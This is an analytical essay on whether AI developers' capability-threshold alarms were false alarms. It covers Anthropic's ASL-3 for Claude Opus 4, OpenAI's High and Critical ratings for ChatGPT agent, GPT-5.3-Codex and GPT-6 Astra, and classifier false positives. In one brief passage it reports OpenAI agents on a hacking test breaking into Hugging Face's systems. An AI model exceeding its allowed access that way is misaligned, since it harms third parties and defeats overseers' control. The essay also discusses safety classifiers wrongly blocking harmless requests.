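| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, for biology | No definitive evidence, but safeguards as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, for cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical, for cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
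| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical, for cybersecurity | The model meets it |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards while still evaluating whether the model needed them. The safeguards include stronger protection against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons.

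The most informative test was a trial with people. Anthropic describes it in the model's system card, a technical report published at release. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

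| Group | Average score | Score relative to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The result for Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule out danger. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. The fivefold level was impossible to reach in this trial, because a perfect score would have been only four times the internet-only group's 25%. (Anthropic also gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8.)

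These groups were too small to show fine differences. If each ± figure is a plausible range for the average, the true uplift could be from 1.3 to 6.3 times for Opus 4 and from 0.8 to 4.4 times for Sonnet 4. On this trial alone, a strict reading of "cannot rule out" would have required ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 too. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without them, partly because Deloitte's experts had found it similar to an earlier model and clearly less capable than Opus 4.

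The test results may not have decided the matter for Opus 4 either. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next frontier model even if it had not yet found them necessary, because it wanted them working before it needed them. That was sensible, but it means the activation is weaker evidence of how dangerous Opus 4 was than one triggered by test results would have been.

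In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial of how much its models helped people. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether developers' tests could support a decision like the one on Opus 4.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks, and treated it as having High capability in biology. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It explained that it chose the High classification because earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and several small improvements could together cross the threshold.

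The test results were mixed. The agent scored no higher than earlier models on questions about fixing failed virology experiments. It correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3, an OpenAI model from April, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. They also thought its mistakes could set back even somewhat experienced people by months. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, concluded that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's own tests.

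OpenAI was right that small steps can add up, so a company that compares each model only with the last one may pass a threshold without seeing a large jump. But this doesn't show which step crossed the threshold. If ChatGPT agent was above it, o3 may have been too, in which case OpenAI's decision not to treat o3 as High was a missed alarm. OpenAI has continued to apply the High rating to later models, including gpt-5-thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex.

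Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI said the November model was below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but that other models would probably cross it soon. It judged the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High as well.

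GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one test for each of three skills that the company had found in past severe attacks: discovering exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI called the required scores "canary thresholds". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all of them, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

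A model had to pass these three tests to be rated High, but passing them was not sufficient. One test used only web applications, another used isolated puzzles, and the third used a simulated network with no defenders. Failing such tests can show that a model is below the threshold, but passing them all can't distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it. A trigger that fires at that point reflects the limit of what the tests can measure, and the model may still be below the threshold.

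GPT-5.2-Codex also scored close to its successor on some of the tests. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex insufficiently consistent, but it scored 87% on the consistency test, compared with 90% for its successor. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on the puzzles. OpenAI also considered the simulated network and other evidence, so the gap in consistency may not have decided the rating.

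### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

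The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead introduced stricter security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet them. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. This limited response seems reasonable for an unconfirmed alarm if the new controls were good enough.

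OpenAI held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, but it is hard to say how much of that delay the alarm caused. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both that incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards during training.

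On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of a web browser that runs code. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model and found two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

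This evidence is much stronger than what OpenAI gave for its earlier activations, because Astra did some of what the definition describes. But the definition requires "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover a browser and an operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on its whole investigation, so outsiders would need the full results to check it.

### Was any of these a false alarm?

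Astra's August alarm was correct if OpenAI's September finding is right. For the other three alarms, nobody has established whether the model had the ability the threshold describes. The absence of a disaster can't settle the question, because safeguards may have prevented one, or people capable of causing one may not have tried.

The best independent evidence concerns biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without the help of AI models. They registered their plan in advance and used independent judges. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved at most ten people or covered only short tasks. In the new study, 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues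 also estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is weak evidence about whether the activations for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were false alarms, because so few people finished. A critic could reasonably cite it, since the models it tested were from the same period, but the percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it. By a standard approximation, AI could have cut the chance of finishing by almost four-fifths or nearly tripled it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the 6.6% completion rate without AI.

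The estimate for single tasks is more precise, but it is also compatible with either view. Its whole interval is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable in its planning trial. However, Anthropic's figure was for a complete plan, and small advantages can multiply over several steps. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the sequence would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The interval also includes the possibility that AI makes no difference to any step, in which case the sequence would be no more likely to succeed.

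The trial also has no bearing on the cybersecurity activations and provides little evidence about newer models. Its results make it less likely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large benefit, but both companies had acted because they could not rule out a significant benefit, and neither could Hong and colleagues.

### Crying wolf since GPT-2

Critics have accused AI developers of raising false alarms since February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce spam and false news. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had dismissed the warning as publicity, and critics were still making similar accusations about newer models in 2026.

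OpenAI had no preset threshold for GPT-2, so it delayed the full model as a precaution. This was probably a false alarm. The delay might explain the lack of misuse before November, but the full model has been freely available ever since without causing the harm that OpenAI feared. The immediate downside was fairly small, since the delay kept one model from the public for nine months. A larger downside may be that it gave people a reason to dismiss later warnings, though nobody has measured that effect. The research on tornado warnings suggests that the effect is possible but does not show how large it would be for AI.

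Developers can make the problem worse by announcing a precaution as though it were a finding. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. On the same day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits" High. If better tests later showed that the model was below the threshold, the system card would still be accurate, but Altman would seem to have raised a false alarm.

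The main reply to the critics is that waiting for proof means acting late. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without its extra safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company was unsure that it was dangerous. Rapid progress supports this argument. Scores on OpenAI's hacking challenges nearly tripled in three months, and the results of Hong and colleagues' trial of mid-2025 models came out in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex. If developers had waited for a trial like that before adding safeguards, people could have used an unprotected model for half a year.

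This reply is a better argument for early safeguards than for dramatic announcements. A classifier works whether or not the public believes the accompanying warning, so a company can switch it on without claiming the model is dangerous. The cry-wolf effect matters more when the response depends on other people, such as when a developer wants governments to test a model or software companies to repair flaws quickly.

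### False alarms inside the safeguards

A developer's safeguards also produce false alarms once they are switched on. Anthropic called these inevitable for its classifiers, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of uses. But requests for help with a weapon are presumably very rare, so even an accurate classifier may block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. As with smoke alarms, people who are interrupted too often may look for a way around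 the protection, such as using a less careful developer's model.

Companies can measure these errors by checking a sample of blocked requests, and Anthropic planned to monitor and reduce its rate. Measuring false alarms at the capability threshold is much harder, because each new model gives only one result and nobody may ever learn whether it was right. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published an acceptable false-positive rate for that threshold. OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", which mean a low false alarm ratio and a high hit rate, but its framework gives no numbers for either. Anthropic keeps some of its test thresholds secret because they concern weapons.

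Developers could partly estimate how often these tests give false alarms by giving them to people whose abilities they already know. If many security students passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests but could not break into a well-defended network, a model's passing would be weak evidence that it could do so. The comparison would be imperfect because a model may pass for different reasons than a person does.
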